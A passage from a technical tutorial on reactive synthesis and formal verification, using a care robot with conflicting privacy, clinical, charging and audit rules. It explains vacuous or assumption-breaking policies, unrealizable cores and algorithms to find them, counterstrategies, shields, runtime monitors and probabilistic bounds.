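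Tools produce such policies in practice. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of six cells. The robot under design must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, assuming that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right ones. Both have to pass through the same two cells in the middle. A sensible policy waits for the other robot to clear the way, but the synthesis tool slugs returned one in which the robot lets the other go up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. It never completes its own task, but it also stops the other robot from completing its task, so the assumption is false and the specification holds. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, the robot parks in the middle passage instead.

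A policy can satisfy the implication either by doing its job or by breaking the assumption, and which kind the tool returns depends on details of its algorithm. A specification that lets a policy break the assumption is called non-well-separated. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, checked 79 specifications for this problem and concluded that it is common.

### Requirements that hold until an assumption fails

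GR(1) tools usually replace the ordinary implication with a strict one. Under strict implication, the system must meet its safety requirements at each step if the environment has met its safety assumptions so far. It may not break a requirement now and rely on making an assumption false later.

This excludes the policy that switches off the call line after breaking R1. GF c is a liveness assumption, so the environment has not violated any safety assumption when the robot enters with the light on. {R1, R2} is again unrealizable, as it should be.

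Strict implication is less effective for liveness requirements. Under GF c → R3, a robot could switch off the line and then stay in the room forever. Strict implication permits this because the assumption is false and the robot doesn't break R3 at any particular step. The robots in the maze also have liveness goals, so the same gap lets one block the other. In the example with requests and grants, strict implication rules out the system that never grants anything, but Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues show that the loophole returns if the system only has to grant each request eventually.

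### Assumptions that the policy cannot falsify

A more thorough remedy is to write only assumptions that the environment can meet whatever the system does. To test this, the verifier treats the assumptions as the environment's requirements and the system as the adversary, then checks whether the environment has a winning strategy. For GF c, the environment has no winning strategy as long as the robot controls the call line.

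The care home could take the switch away from the robot, or weaken the assumption to "again and again, a call comes or the line is off". Switching off the line would then make the assumption true, so the robot would still have to meet its requirements. In a long specification, the cause of the problem may be hard to see. Maoz and Ringert's tool computes a strategy the system can use to force the environment to break its assumptions, and finds a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem.

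Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues consider the role-swapping condition rather strong, and the maze shows why. Each robot can block the other, so whether the second robot reaches its corners always depends on what the first one does. But without the assumption that the second robot reaches them, it might sit in the middle forever, making the task impossible. Systems that share a corridor, a road or a computer network will often need assumptions like this one.

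### Policies that leave the environment able to comply

The developers can restrict the policy instead of changing the assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues require the policy to be non-conflicting: after every finite history it can produce, the environment must still be able to meet its liveness assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm returns the sensible policy that waits for the other robot. For the care robot with GF c, a non-conflicting policy would have to leave the call line in a state where calls can still come. The environment could then let a call coincide with the light and keep calling afterwards, so the assumption would hold and the robot would break a rule. No non-conflicting policy can therefore follow all the rules, and the verifier again reports a conflict between privacy and clinical care.

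The extra condition can't be added to the specification as another LTL requirement, because it isn't a property of individual traces. A trace on which no patient ever calls is harmless if patients could have called, but not if the robot made calling impossible. Which case applies depends on the other traces that could have occurred. The algorithm therefore needs four nested fixed-point loops instead of the three in ordinary GR(1) synthesis, but its worst-case time is still quadratic in the number of states.

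A non-conflicting policy only has to leave the environment some possibility, however slim, of meeting its assumptions. If the robot could switch the line on and off, it might leave the line on for one step in every thousand. Patients could still call infinitely often, so the policy would be non-conflicting, but most of their calls would never get through. An assumption with a time limit, such as "a call comes at least once a day", would be harder to get around this way. But it is a safety assumption, and the condition of Majumdar and colleagues protects only liveness assumptions.

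Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, synthesize systems that never prevent the environment from meeting any of its assumptions. They also give faster ways to detect specifications that let a system force the environment to break its assumptions. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe a weaker condition, which allows a system to force a broken assumption only if every other system that meets the requirements would have had to do so too. This makes sense when an assumption and a requirement are incompatible after some history, though whoever wrote the assumption may want to know about that history.

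All these conditions concern assumptions that the system breaks, but the environment can also break an assumption on its own. In another example from Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, engineers design a flight control system under the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 100 arrive, a system that satisfies the implication may stop serving any of them, although it could have handled most. The paper compares eleven approaches to assumptions, and none achieves all four of the paper's aims: correctness while the assumptions hold, reasonable service when they don't, continued effort when success depends on luck, and cooperation with the environment.

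### Synthesis of non-vacuous systems

A policy can also satisfy every requirement without making any assumption false, yet avoid the work the rules were meant to regulate. If the wiring guarantees that the call and the light never coincide, a robot that switches off the line before any call and then never enters the room satisfies R1 to R4. With the weakened assumption about the line, the robot doesn't make any assumption false either.

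In *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017), Bloem, Chockler and colleagues build the vacuity check into synthesis. The system must meet the specification on every trace and also have an interesting witness for each part of the specification. For R1, the witness is a trace on which the robot enters the room, and for R2, it is a trace on which the robot is outside at some step. This requirement excludes both a robot that never enters the room and one that never leaves it.

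The main example is an arbiter that must eventually grant each of two kinds of request, but never both at once. The smallest solution has two states and alternates between the grants, whether or not there are requests. With the extra condition, the tool must find an arbiter that can stop giving a particular grant when there are no requests for it. The tool fixes the number of states and passes all the conditions to a constraint solver, which searches for a system of that size. It can then repeat the search for systems with more and more interesting witnesses.

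To test whether such systems come closer to what users want, the researchers deleted some of the requirements from three complete arbiter specifications. In all three cases, non-vacuous synthesis from the incomplete version produced a system that also satisfied the deleted requirements. This is encouraging, but three small arbiters are a narrow test, and the researchers stress that the method doesn't guarantee this result. The method also takes longer on average than ordinary synthesis.

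The repeated search may never reach a best system. Some specifications allow an endless series of larger systems, each with more interesting witnesses than the one before. In other cases, two desirable witnesses exclude each other, and somebody has to choose between them. The basic condition is also easy to satisfy, because one witness per part is enough. A specification that demanded a trace on which a patient calls would rule out a robot that switches off the line at the start, but not one that answers a single call and then switches it off.

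No remedy of this kind can protect anything that the world model leaves out. The synthesized controller for an early version of Maoz and Ringert's forklift met its specification. While the forklift was carrying cargo, the controller commanded a second lift, and the motor destroyed the lifting mechanism. The specification didn't forbid a second lift, and the model didn't include the possibility that the mechanism could break. Maoz and Ringert added a variable that records whether the forklift is loaded, and a requirement that it never lifts while loaded.

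## Finding which requirements conflict

When a verifier reports that R1 to R4 are unrealizable, the developers know that no policy can comply with all four rules, but not which rules conflict. They can work this out by hand for four rules, but the specification of a real system can be hundreds of pages long (Schuppan, 2012, *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution*), and then they need a program to find the conflict.

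Such programs look for a core, a set of requirements that is unsatisfiable or unrealizable by itself but becomes satisfiable or realizable if we remove any one of them. A core is "smallest" only in this sense, so another core of the same specification may have fewer requirements.

### Removing one requirement at a time

The simplest procedure starts with the whole set. It drops one requirement and checks the rest. If the rest is still unrealizable, the requirement stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. The procedure then moves on to the next requirement. For the care robot, it goes like this:

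| Rule dropped | Rules checked | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R2, R3, R4 | Unrealizable | Leave R1 out |
| R2 | R3, R4 | Realizable: the robot never enters | Put R2 back |
| R3 | R2, R4 | Realizable: the robot answers and logs every call | Put R3 back |
| R4 | R2, R3 | Unrealizable | Leave R4 out |

The result is the core {R2, R3}, the conflict between clinical care and charging. If we go through the rules in the opposite order, we leave out R4 and R3, put R2 and R1 back in, and get {R1, R2}, the conflict between privacy and clinical care. These are the only two cores, and R4 is in neither.

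One pass is enough because adding a requirement to an unrealizable set cannot make it realizable. If removing R2 made the set realizable, every smaller set without R2 is also realizable, so R2 doesn't need to be tested again. A specification with n requirements therefore takes n checks. The same procedure works for unsatisfiable sets, with a satisfiability test at each step.

### Faster searches

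Each check for an unrealizable core means solving a realizability game, which can be slow. DDMin, an algorithm that programmers also use to shrink inputs that make software fail, tries to discard many requirements at once:

1. Split the set into two parts and check each part alone. If one is unrealizable, discard the other and start again with that part.
2. If neither is, check what remains when each part in turn is left out. If the remainder is unrealizable, continue with it.
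3. If this fails too, split the set into twice as many parts and repeat. Stop when the parts are single requirements and none can be left out.

Suppose DDMin splits the care robot's rules into {R1, R2} and {R3, R4}. The first check shows that {R1, R2} is unrealizable, and two more show that R1 and R2 are each realizable alone, so DDMin finds a core in three checks instead of four. If it instead splits the rules into {R1, R3} and {R2, R4}, both parts are realizable and it needs 19 checks. Caching earlier results can cut this to five, because every subset of a realizable set is realizable.

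The number of checks DDMin needs grows with the logarithm of the number of requirements in the best case and with the square of that number in the worst. The deletion procedure needs fewer checks in the worst case, but *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which DDMin was almost always much faster, especially on large specifications.

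Maoz and Shalom's own algorithm, QuickCore, works on GR(1) specifications. Games with fewer liveness requirements are usually much quicker to solve, so QuickCore first checks the specification without any. If what remains is still unrealizable, it discards all the liveness requirements and assumptions, then minimises the safety requirements with DDMin. On one set of student specifications, QuickCore was about 17 times faster than DDMin where DDMin took 10 to 100 seconds, and more than 60 times faster where DDMin took longer. It was somewhat slower on many problems that DDMin solved within a tenth of a second.

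The care robot has one liveness requirement, R3. Since R1, R2 and R4 are unrealizable without it, QuickCore discards R3 at once and returns {R1, R2}. It will never return the conflict over charging, even if the developers rerun it on these four rules.

### Breaking every core

Every unrealizable set contains at least one core, so the developers have to break every core to make the requirements realizable. Deleting only the privacy rule, for example, leaves the core {R2, R3}.

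We can work out the smallest sets of rules whose removal does this. To break {R1, R2}, we must remove R1 or R2:

- If we remove R2, this also breaks {R2, R3}, so {R2} is enough.
- If we remove R1 and keep R2, we must also remove R3 to break {R2, R3}. This gives {R1, R3}.

The sets {R2} and {R1, R3} are called minimal hitting sets, and any other set that breaks both cores contains one of them. A robot that never enters the room complies once R2 is deleted, and one that never leaves the room and logs every step complies once R1 and R3 are deleted. Neither robot is much use to the care home, so the people who wrote the rules will usually want to weaken a rule instead of deleting it.

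A weakened rule may still conflict with the others. Suppose the clinician limits R2 to calls made while the privacy light is off. This resolves the conflict with R1, but if the call button jams while the light is off, the robot still can't leave to charge. The change resolves only one of the two cores that contain R2, so the developers need to repeat the realizability check after each change.

The arbiter that Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe has the same structure. Each of its two processes has a rule that its requests must be granted, and each of these rules forms a core with the rule that forbids grants while the external signal is off. Removing the rule about the signal would break both cores, but Kress-Gazit and Torfah keep it and weaken the other two, allowing a request to go unanswered if the signal never comes on.

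### Finding all the cores

Maoz and Shalom's second algorithm, Punch, finds every core. It first computes one core, then removes each member of that core from the full specification in turn and checks the rest. For the care robot:

1. Punch finds {R1, R2}.
2. Without R1, the other three rules are still unrealizable, so they contain another core.
3. Without R2, the other three are realizable, so every core contains R2.
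4. Punch searches R2, R3 and R4, and finds {R2, R3}.
5. Without R3, that search has only R2 and R4 left. They are realizable, so there are no more cores.

By the third step, Punch has identified the rules that belong to every core. These are the only rules that the developers could remove individually to make the specification realizable. Finding them takes one core computation and one further check for each member of that core, even if listing all the cores would take far longer.

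One of Maoz and Shalom's examples is a lift that serves three floors. It starts on the lowest floor, must visit every floor again and again, and may not move up unless somebody has pressed a button, so if nobody ever does, it can't leave the lowest floor. QuickCore returns a core of three rules: the starting floor, the ban on moving up without a request, and the requirement to visit the second floor. The specification has six cores, and the ban on moving up is the only rule in all of them. The starting floor is in only two, so an engineer who saw only QuickCore's result might change the starting floor and leave the other four cores in place.

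In the worst case, the number of cores grows exponentially with the number of requirements. Suppose 25 patients each have a rule that the robot must visit them during a 12-hour shift, and each visit takes an hour. The robot can follow any 12 of these rules but no 13, so each of the 5,200,300 possible sets of 13 rules is a core. No algorithm can list them all quickly, and the list would be too long to read. It is more useful to report that the robot has time for only 12 visits.

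The same is true of unsatisfiable cores. In *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas*, Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2024) study a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces, which people use to describe business processes. They note that a formula can have exponentially many cores, although computing one needs only polynomial space. Their program, which they believe is the first to list all the cores in this logic, searches traces up to a limited length, which can produce false cores. For example, if one condition requires β to be true five steps from now and another requires it to be false then, each looks impossible by itself when the program considers only traces of up to three steps. The program therefore checks each candidate again without the limit, and can then search longer traces.

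### Core sizes and computing times

Maoz and Shalom tested their algorithms on specifications that third-year computer science students had written for Lego robots in project classes. Of 227 specifications in two collections, 40 were unrealizable.

| | SYNTECH15 | SYNTECH17 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealizable specifications | 14 | 26 |
| Average size of the core QuickCore found | 5.1 requirements | 4.5 requirements |
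| Median share of all requirements in that core | 19% | 18% |
| Specifications with more than one core | 8 | 20 |
| Specifications with at least 10 cores | 2 | 7 |
| Specifications with at least 100 cores | 0 | 4 |
| All cores found within 10 minutes | 14 | 22 |

A developer would typically have to read about five requirements instead of 25. But 28 of the 40 specifications had more than one core, so a tool that stops after finding one will often give an incomplete diagnosis. Punch found all the cores within ten minutes for only five or six of 30 larger specifications, depending on the version. Researchers had derived these larger specifications from hardware designs and enlarged them artificially.

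Maoz and Shalom caution that the students had no experience writing temporal specifications, so professional engineers may make different mistakes. They also didn't test whether seeing a core helps people understand the conflict.

### Counterstrategies

A core identifies the conflicting rules but not how they conflict. A counterstrategy shows how, by giving a plan for the environment that forces every policy to break some requirement. Firman, Maoz and Ringert (2017) add in *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* that the environment must satisfy every assumption made about it while following this plan. Otherwise the plan might rely on events that the developers have ruled out.

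The counterstrategy for {R1, R2} is a single step in which a call comes while the privacy light is on. The robot breaks R1 if it enters and R2 if it stays out. The privacy officer and the clinician can replay this without knowing any formal logic. One of them plays the robot and tries to find a response that keeps both rules.

For {R2, R3}, the counterstrategy is a call that never ends. No finite replay can show a violation of R3, so a useful display must indicate that the call continues forever.

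In both cases the sequence of inputs is fixed in advance. Kress-Gazit and Torfah call such a sequence a countertrace and note that some unrealizable specifications have none. An example is their rule that an input must match an output the system has already chosen. For each fixed sequence of inputs, some system happens to match it, so the environment has to react to each output.

A counterstrategy that reacts to the robot must include a response to everything the robot might do, so it can be too large to read. Computing a core first can make it smaller. Once the developers know that {R1, R2} is unrealizable by itself, they can leave the log out of the counterstrategy.

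### What the tools show

Spectra, the tool set that Maoz and Ringert describe, highlights the members of a core in the engineer's specification. It can also print a counterstrategy as text. For a large counterstrategy, it produces a smaller diagram with notes on how the environment forces a violation, and the engineer can step through the diagram.

A definition can be part of the conflict, so a tool may need to highlight definitions as well as requirements. In one of Maoz and Shalom's examples, an output b must be true at the start and must always equal a variable a, which records some fact about the past. The definition of a makes it false at the start. A tool that looks for the core only among the requirements reports the two rules about b, although they are realizable without the definition. Maoz and Shalom's version also marks the line that gives a its starting value.

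LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that implements N-Check, reports both a core and an example. It finds a situation in which a rule can't be followed, adds that situation to the rules as a fact, and uses a solver to prove that no trace satisfies them all. It can then highlight the individual clauses used in the proof. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must keep a patient company after a fall, with an exception for some patients, but must not do so when the robot calls for support. The tool shows a fall and a call for support at the same moment, reports that the first rule's response is blocked, and highlights the conflicting clauses.

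The original display also listed every measurement at each moment, including whether the patient was underdressed, which is irrelevant to this conflict. The new version that Kolyakov and colleagues tested removed more than 80 per cent of these values. In the driver-attentiveness system, this cut the number of measurements from 21 to 3. Each of the two people who had worked with all 21 used only one.

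### What the eight stakeholders found

Feng and colleagues' study of 233 rules is the best evidence on how people from different professions use such diagnoses. The stakeholders met with the tool's developers to decide whether each of the 20 situational conflicts was real and how to resolve it. They judged all 20 to be real. They said it helped to know which rules and clauses to look at, and to see the situation and the blocked response. This led them to discuss which response should have priority.

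Across all the problems in the study, including gaps and redundancies, 60 per cent of the changes added a rule, 23 per cent refined one, 10 per cent deleted one and 7 per cent merged rules. The mix seems to depend on the type of problem. In the three case studies without conflicts, 14 of 19 changes added a rule. In the driver-attentiveness system, where eight of the 16 problems were conflicts, 13 of 21 changes refined or merged rules, and only two deleted one. This fits a preference among authors for weakening a rule over deleting it, although the published figures don't link each change to a particular problem.

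The stakeholders also wanted a method for resolving problems and suggestions for specific repairs, and they would have preferred to use the tool while writing the rules. The study shows that non-engineers can work with these diagnoses when the developers are present, but it gives less evidence of how well they would manage alone.

### What a core leaves open

Removing either R1 or R2 resolves the conflict in the core {R1, R2}, so the core gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other. Neither rule is necessarily wrong, since the privacy officer and the clinician may both have written exactly what they meant. Deciding whose rule should take priority requires ranking their concerns.

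Whether R2 seems to be at fault depends partly on how the writers divided up the rules. R2 belongs to both cores and is the only rule whose removal is enough by itself. If the writers had combined R1 and R3 into a single requirement about when the robot must be outside, the only core would be that requirement and R2. Removing either would then be enough, although the robot's duties would be the same.

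The fault may also lie in the world model. With the small battery from the previous section, R2 is unrealizable by itself, so {R2} is the only core. The clinician's rule may be reasonable, and the care home may just need a robot with a better power supply. If it buys one that can stay in the room indefinitely, {R1, R2} and {R2, R3} will appear as new cores. Both conflicts already existed, but neither set counted as a core while R2 was unrealizable by itself.

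## Guarantees that hold without changing the requirements

Breaking every core means weakening or dropping a rule, and the people who wrote R1 to R4 may need weeks to agree on a change. Meanwhile, the verifier can prove weaker claims about the existing rules. It can guarantee some of the rules, all of them under an extra assumption, or the safety rules up to the first conflict. It can also bound the probability of a violation.

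### Some of the requirements

A proof that the policy r = c ("be in the room exactly when there is a call") meets R2 concerns only that policy and that rule, so it remains correct even if R2 conflicts with other rules. Contradictory premises are a more serious problem, because anything can be proved from them. But few proofs use every premise. If the premises a proof uses are consistent, and the policy can produce a trace that satisfies them, the proof doesn't depend on the contradiction.

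The verifier can find these premises by working backwards through the proof. When a solver proves a requirement by refuting its negation, each step of the refutation follows from earlier steps, a premise or the negation. The verifier follows these steps back from the final contradiction to the premises they rest on, then searches for a trace that satisfies just those premises. If no such trace exists, a different proof may still exist, so the verifier can leave out one of the premises and look for another proof without it.

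The three contradictory premises about the care home show what this test can and can't establish. The electrician assumed G ¬(c ∧ p), the ward manager assumed G(c → p), and the statistician assumed F c.

| Claim | Premises the proof uses |
|---|---|
| The policy r = c meets R2. | None |
| The policy r = c meets R1. | The electrician's |
| A robot that never enters the room meets R2. | The electrician's and the ward manager's, which together imply that no call ever comes |
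| A robot that never enters the room breaks R2. | The statistician's |

All four proofs are correct and each uses consistent premises, but the last two reach opposite conclusions. At least one of the three premises must therefore be false. Only the first claim is guaranteed to hold whichever premise that is. The other claims are only as reliable as the premises they use, so somebody has to check those premises in the care home.

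The verifier can also guarantee full compliance with a realizable subset of the rules. Removing a minimal hitting set leaves a maximal subset of this kind. For the care robot, the maximal subsets are {R1, R3, R4} and {R2, R4}, and synthesis will produce a policy for either one that complies on every trace. No single policy can satisfy both subsets, because together they contain all four rules.

Separate proofs can therefore mislead. Each of the four rules is realizable by itself, so a developer could truthfully report that the verifier has certified a policy for every rule, even though no policy can meet the whole specification. The proofs guarantee the whole set only if they concern the same policy and their premises can all be true at once.

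A guarantee for a subset of the rules also leaves the others unprotected. A robot that never enters the room meets R1, R3 and R4. So does a robot that logs its visits, answers every call while the privacy light is off, and goes outside at every tenth step to charge. The clinician would much prefer the second robot, but the guarantee is the same for both.

Even when a policy is too complex to verify, developers can enforce a realizable set of safety rules on it by adding a small component, called a shield, and verifying only the shield. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a shield that reads a system's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break a rule. In the paper's example, a traffic light controller at a crossing may never show green to both roads and must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches. If the controller shows two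 greens and no emergency vehicle is coming, the shield turns one of them red. It interferes as little as possible, so the controller keeps any useful behaviour that the rules don't mention.

A shield for R1 and R4 would keep the care robot out while the light is on and log every visit, whatever the underlying policy chose. But no shield can enforce R1 and R2 together, because the shield and the robot together form a policy, and no policy can satisfy both. Shielding also handles only safety properties, so it can't enforce R3.

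### All the requirements under an assumption

The policy r = c, l = r meets all four rules if the call and the light never coincide and calls always end. In formulas, the assumption is G ¬(c ∧ p) ∧ GF ¬c. The proof is short, and each rule needs at most one part of the assumption:

| Rule | Part of the assumption used | Why the policy meets the rule |
|---|---|---|
| R1, privacy | G ¬(c ∧ p) | While the light is on there is no call, so the robot is outside. |
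| R2, clinical | None | The robot is in the room at every call. |
| R3, charging | GF ¬c | The robot is outside whenever there is no call, which happens again and again. |
| R4, audit | None | The robot logs whenever it is in the room. |

If the assumption about the light turns out to be false, the developers lose only the guarantee for R1.

In a larger specification, a program has to find the assumption. According to Kress-Gazit and Torfah, most methods repeatedly compute a counterstrategy, add an assumption that excludes it, and recheck realizability. For the care robot, the first counterstrategy might be a call while the light is on, which leads to the assumption G ¬(c ∧ p), and the second might be a call that never ends, which leads to GF ¬c.

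In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) compute the assumption directly from the realizability game. The assumption must make the specification realizable, and the environment must be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. The second condition excludes assumptions that a policy could make false to avoid meeting its requirements. It also means that no allowed assumption can make an unsatisfiable specification such as {R5, R6} realizable, because such a specification is realizable only vacuously, under an assumption that no trace satisfies.

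Their algorithm has two steps:

1. Find the states from which the system and the environment could still satisfy the specification if they cooperated. Forbid every choice by the environment that leads out of these states. This gives the safety part of the assumption.
2. Mark some of the remaining choices as fair. If the game keeps returning to a state with a fair choice, the environment must make that choice again and again. This gives the liveness part.

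In the care robot's game, no output satisfies the rules when a call comes with the light on, even if the environment cooperates. The first step therefore forbids this input as long as the robot has kept the rules. The environment can still send calls forever, which keeps the robot in the room and breaks R3. In the second step, it is enough to mark one choice as fair, namely "no call, light off" when the robot is in the room.

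### What "minimal" means

Chatterjee and colleagues want the assumption to restrict the environment as little as possible, but they show that there may be no single weakest assumption. In one example, a system must either keep an output on until one signal arrives or keep it off until another arrives. Assuming that the first signal will arrive is enough for the system to succeed, and so is assuming that the second will, but assuming only that one of them will arrive is not, because the system has to choose an output before it knows which.

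The weakest assumption may also be a bad choice, because it can restrict the system. Suppose we weaken G ¬(c ∧ p) to "call and light never coincide, unless the robot at some time enters the room without a call". {R1, R2} is still realizable, because the robot can avoid such visits. But it now has to avoid them, even though both rules allow a visit without a call while the light is off.

For these reasons, Chatterjee and colleagues count restrictions on the environment's choices instead of comparing sets of traces. Their algorithm first forbids the smallest possible set of choices, provided that the assumption never excludes a choice that could still lead to success. This set is unique, and the algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

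For the second step, finding the smallest set of fair choices is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The algorithm instead finds a locally minimal set by starting with every choice marked as fair and removing the marks one at a time, as long as the specification stays realizable. The order of removal can affect which marks remain. For the care robot, the algorithm may keep either "no call, light off" or "no call, light on", since the robot can leave in both cases. Either assumption is more demanding than GF ¬c, which allows the light to be on or off when the calls pause. A locally minimal assumption can therefore exclude traces on which the policy would have worked.

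The assumption that the algorithm computes can also be hard to read. In the main example, a system must eventually grant every request but may not give a grant in the step after a "cancel" signal or another grant. The environment can send "cancel" forever, so the specification is unrealizable. The algorithm's assumption is weaker than either "no cancel signal ever comes" or "the cancel signal pauses again and again", but Chatterjee and colleagues could not express it as a formula in linear temporal logic and had to draw it as a diagram. Stakeholders may find it easier to judge a slightly stronger assumption that fits in one sentence.

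### Assuming the hard case away

In the same example, Chatterjee and colleagues reject the assumption that no cancel signal ever comes, although it makes the specification realizable. A system built on this assumption could ignore the signal. The milder assumptions allow the signal and only require that it be absent often enough.

The conflict between privacy and clinical care has no such intermediate option. A single step with a call and the light on breaks R1 or R2, so an assumption about the inputs alone has to exclude every such step. Assuming G ¬(c ∧ p) therefore means assuming that the situation in which the two stakeholders disagree will never arise. The algorithm derives this assumption from the rules alone, without information about the building, so its output is no evidence that the assumption is true. The conditional guarantee is valuable if the care home's wiring switches the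 light off at every call, but otherwise it is just a precise description of the cases nobody has dealt with.

How much a false assumption matters depends on the requirement. Ehlers and Raman compute how many temporary violations of its assumptions a system can tolerate. It can often tolerate violations of safety assumptions that serve only a liveness requirement. For instance, the care robot might rely on the assumption that no call lasts longer than ten steps. A call of 30 steps would violate this, but R3 sets no deadline, so the robot can still meet it by charging afterwards. R1 and R2, however, can't both be met if a call and the light coincide even once.

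The number of tolerated violations can also reveal mistakes in a specification. In one of Ehlers and Raman's examples, a delivery robot had to avoid an obstacle one cell away from its goal, so they expected it to tolerate one error in its movements, but the analysis gave five. The specification let the robot avoid all deliveries by never reporting that it was ready for one. Once they required it to report this repeatedly, the number fell to one.

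### The safety rules until the first conflict

The policy r = c, l = r also has a guarantee that needs no assumption about the inputs. On every trace, the robot keeps R1, R2 and R4 at every step before the first one at which call and light coincide. As a formula, this is

((p → ¬r) ∧ (c → r) ∧ (r → l)) W (c ∧ p),

where φ W ψ ("φ weak until ψ") means that φ holds at every step until ψ first becomes true, and forever if it never does.

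This guarantee follows from the conditional one. Suppose a policy broke R1, R2 or R4 before the call and the light had ever coincided. From then on, the patient and the staff could behave so that the two never coincide and calls always end. The assumption would then hold even though the policy had broken a rule, which contradicts the conditional guarantee. The argument works because the environment can still meet its assumption after any such history. It would fail if the policy could prevent this, for example by jamming the call button so that the call never ends.

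The formula omits R3 because no finite history can violate it, so a guarantee that holds only up to the conflict would not usefully constrain charging. The formula also sets no minimum on how long the robot must keep the safety rules. The conflict may come at the first step, and the formula permits any behavior afterwards.

For this policy, the verifier can also prove that R2 and R4 hold on every trace, that the robot breaks R1 only at steps where call and light coincide, and that it returns to normal behaviour as soon as they no longer coincide. Such a guarantee is more informative because it also covers the time after a conflict.

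### Detecting the conflict

A monitor is a program that checks the trace while the system runs. For the care robot, the monitor only has to check at each step whether c and p are both true. The robot receives both inputs before it moves, so the monitor can warn it in the same step.

The monitor can't check the other half of the assumption, GF ¬c, because a jammed call button looks the same as a very long call for as long as both last. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to show that sometimes no finite history can settle whether a requirement holds. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) explains that a monitor can detect a violation of a safety property after finitely many steps, but would need the entire infinite trace to confirm that there is none. A monitor that has raised no alarm has therefore shown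 only that the assumption about call and light has held so far.

Sometimes a monitor can give a warning before any rule is broken. Ehlers and Finkbeiner, in *Monitoring Realizability*, distinguish four verdicts:

- Violation: no continuation of the trace satisfies the specification.
- Unrealizable: some continuations satisfy it, but the environment can force a violation.
- Realizable: some continuations violate it, but the system can prevent a violation.
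- Fulfilled: every continuation satisfies it.

Ehlers and Finkbeiner use the example of a car's ignition, which must charge a coil before every spark and may start charging only when the driver requests ignition. If it doesn't start charging right after a request, it can't produce the spark unless the driver makes another request. An ordinary monitor reports nothing then, because the driver might still make one. Ehlers and Finkbeiner's monitor reports "unrealizable", and it returns to "realizable" if a second request comes and the system charges the coil. It can also determine whether the environment can force the violation within finitely many steps, in which case the warning is more urgent.

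If the developers give this monitor R1 to R4, it reports "unrealizable" from the first step, because the environment can cause a conflict at any time. If they give it "the assumption implies R1 to R4", it starts at "realizable". When call and light coincide, the assumption becomes permanently false, which makes the implication permanently true. The monitor then switches to "fulfilled", its best verdict, at the same moment the robot is forced to break a rule. The developers therefore have to monitor the assumption separately.

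### What a fallback would have to guarantee

A warning is useful only if something can act on it. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose monitoring the world model's assumptions at run time and handing control to a backup system when those assumptions fail. They point out that shutting a system down may itself be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car. For self-driving cars, they suggest a backup with a smaller specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings.

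Switching off the care robot during a conflict also breaks a rule, wherever the robot stops. The fallback can determine only which rule the robot breaks, and somebody has to rank the two rules in advance to decide this, as the next section explains.

The fallback's own requirements must be realizable without the assumption that has just failed, and from every state in which the fallback may take over. Suppose the fallback has to answer every call, and the robot has the small battery from an earlier section, which loses one unit for each step in the room. Even if calls never come at two consecutive steps, a fallback that takes over with an empty battery can't answer a call that comes at once. The verifier should therefore compute the states from which the fallback can succeed and prove that the main policy stays within them while it is in control. Otherwise, the guarantees for the two policies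 may both be correct, and the fallback may still fail because it takes over in a state its guarantee doesn't cover.

Someone also has to specify when the fallback returns control. In Bloem and colleagues' design, the shield may deviate from the original system's outputs for at most k consecutive steps after that system commits a violation. If a second violation occurs during this recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations. The k-step limit applies to rules that are realizable together. If the light stays on throughout a long call, R1 and R2 conflict for the whole call, and no fallback can shorten the conflict.

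### A limit on the probability of a violation

If the premises include probabilities, the verifier can calculate how likely a conflict is. Suppose that at each step a call comes with probability 0.01 and the light is on with probability 0.2, independently of each other and of all other steps. Both happen in a given step with probability 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, and the robot must then break R1 or R2. The probability that this happens at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.18, so every policy has at least that probability of breaking one of these rules within 100 steps.

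In a world model with many states, the verifier can compute the same kind of bound by working backwards. Let vₙ be the highest probability of keeping both rules for n steps under any policy, so v₀ = 1. The next input makes a violation unavoidable with probability 0.002. Otherwise, some output keeps both rules, and the robot faces the same problem with one fewer step. This gives vₙ₊₁ = 0.998 × vₙ, so v₁₀₀ = 0.998¹⁰⁰. If the robot has a battery, the verifier computes a separate value for each battery level, choosing the best output for each input and averaging over the inputs.

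A policy attains the bound exactly when it keeps both rules at every step before the first coincidence. Several very different policies do:

| Policy | Breaks R1 within 100 steps | Breaks R2 within 100 steps | Breaks at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = c: answer every call | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| r = c ∧ ¬p: answer only while the light is off | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| r = ¬p: stay in the room whenever the light is off | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
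| r = c, but toss a coin when call and light coincide | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Never enter | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Never leave | Almost 1 | 0 | Almost 1 |

The first four policies are equally good by this measure, although they treat the patient differently. A policy that answers calls correctly until the first coincidence and then never enters the room again scores just as well, because the measure ignores everything after the first violation. Counting the steps at which the robot breaks a rule would show this policy's flaw. The lowest possible expected count is 0.2 in 100 steps, which r = c achieves and the policy that stops entering the room does not.

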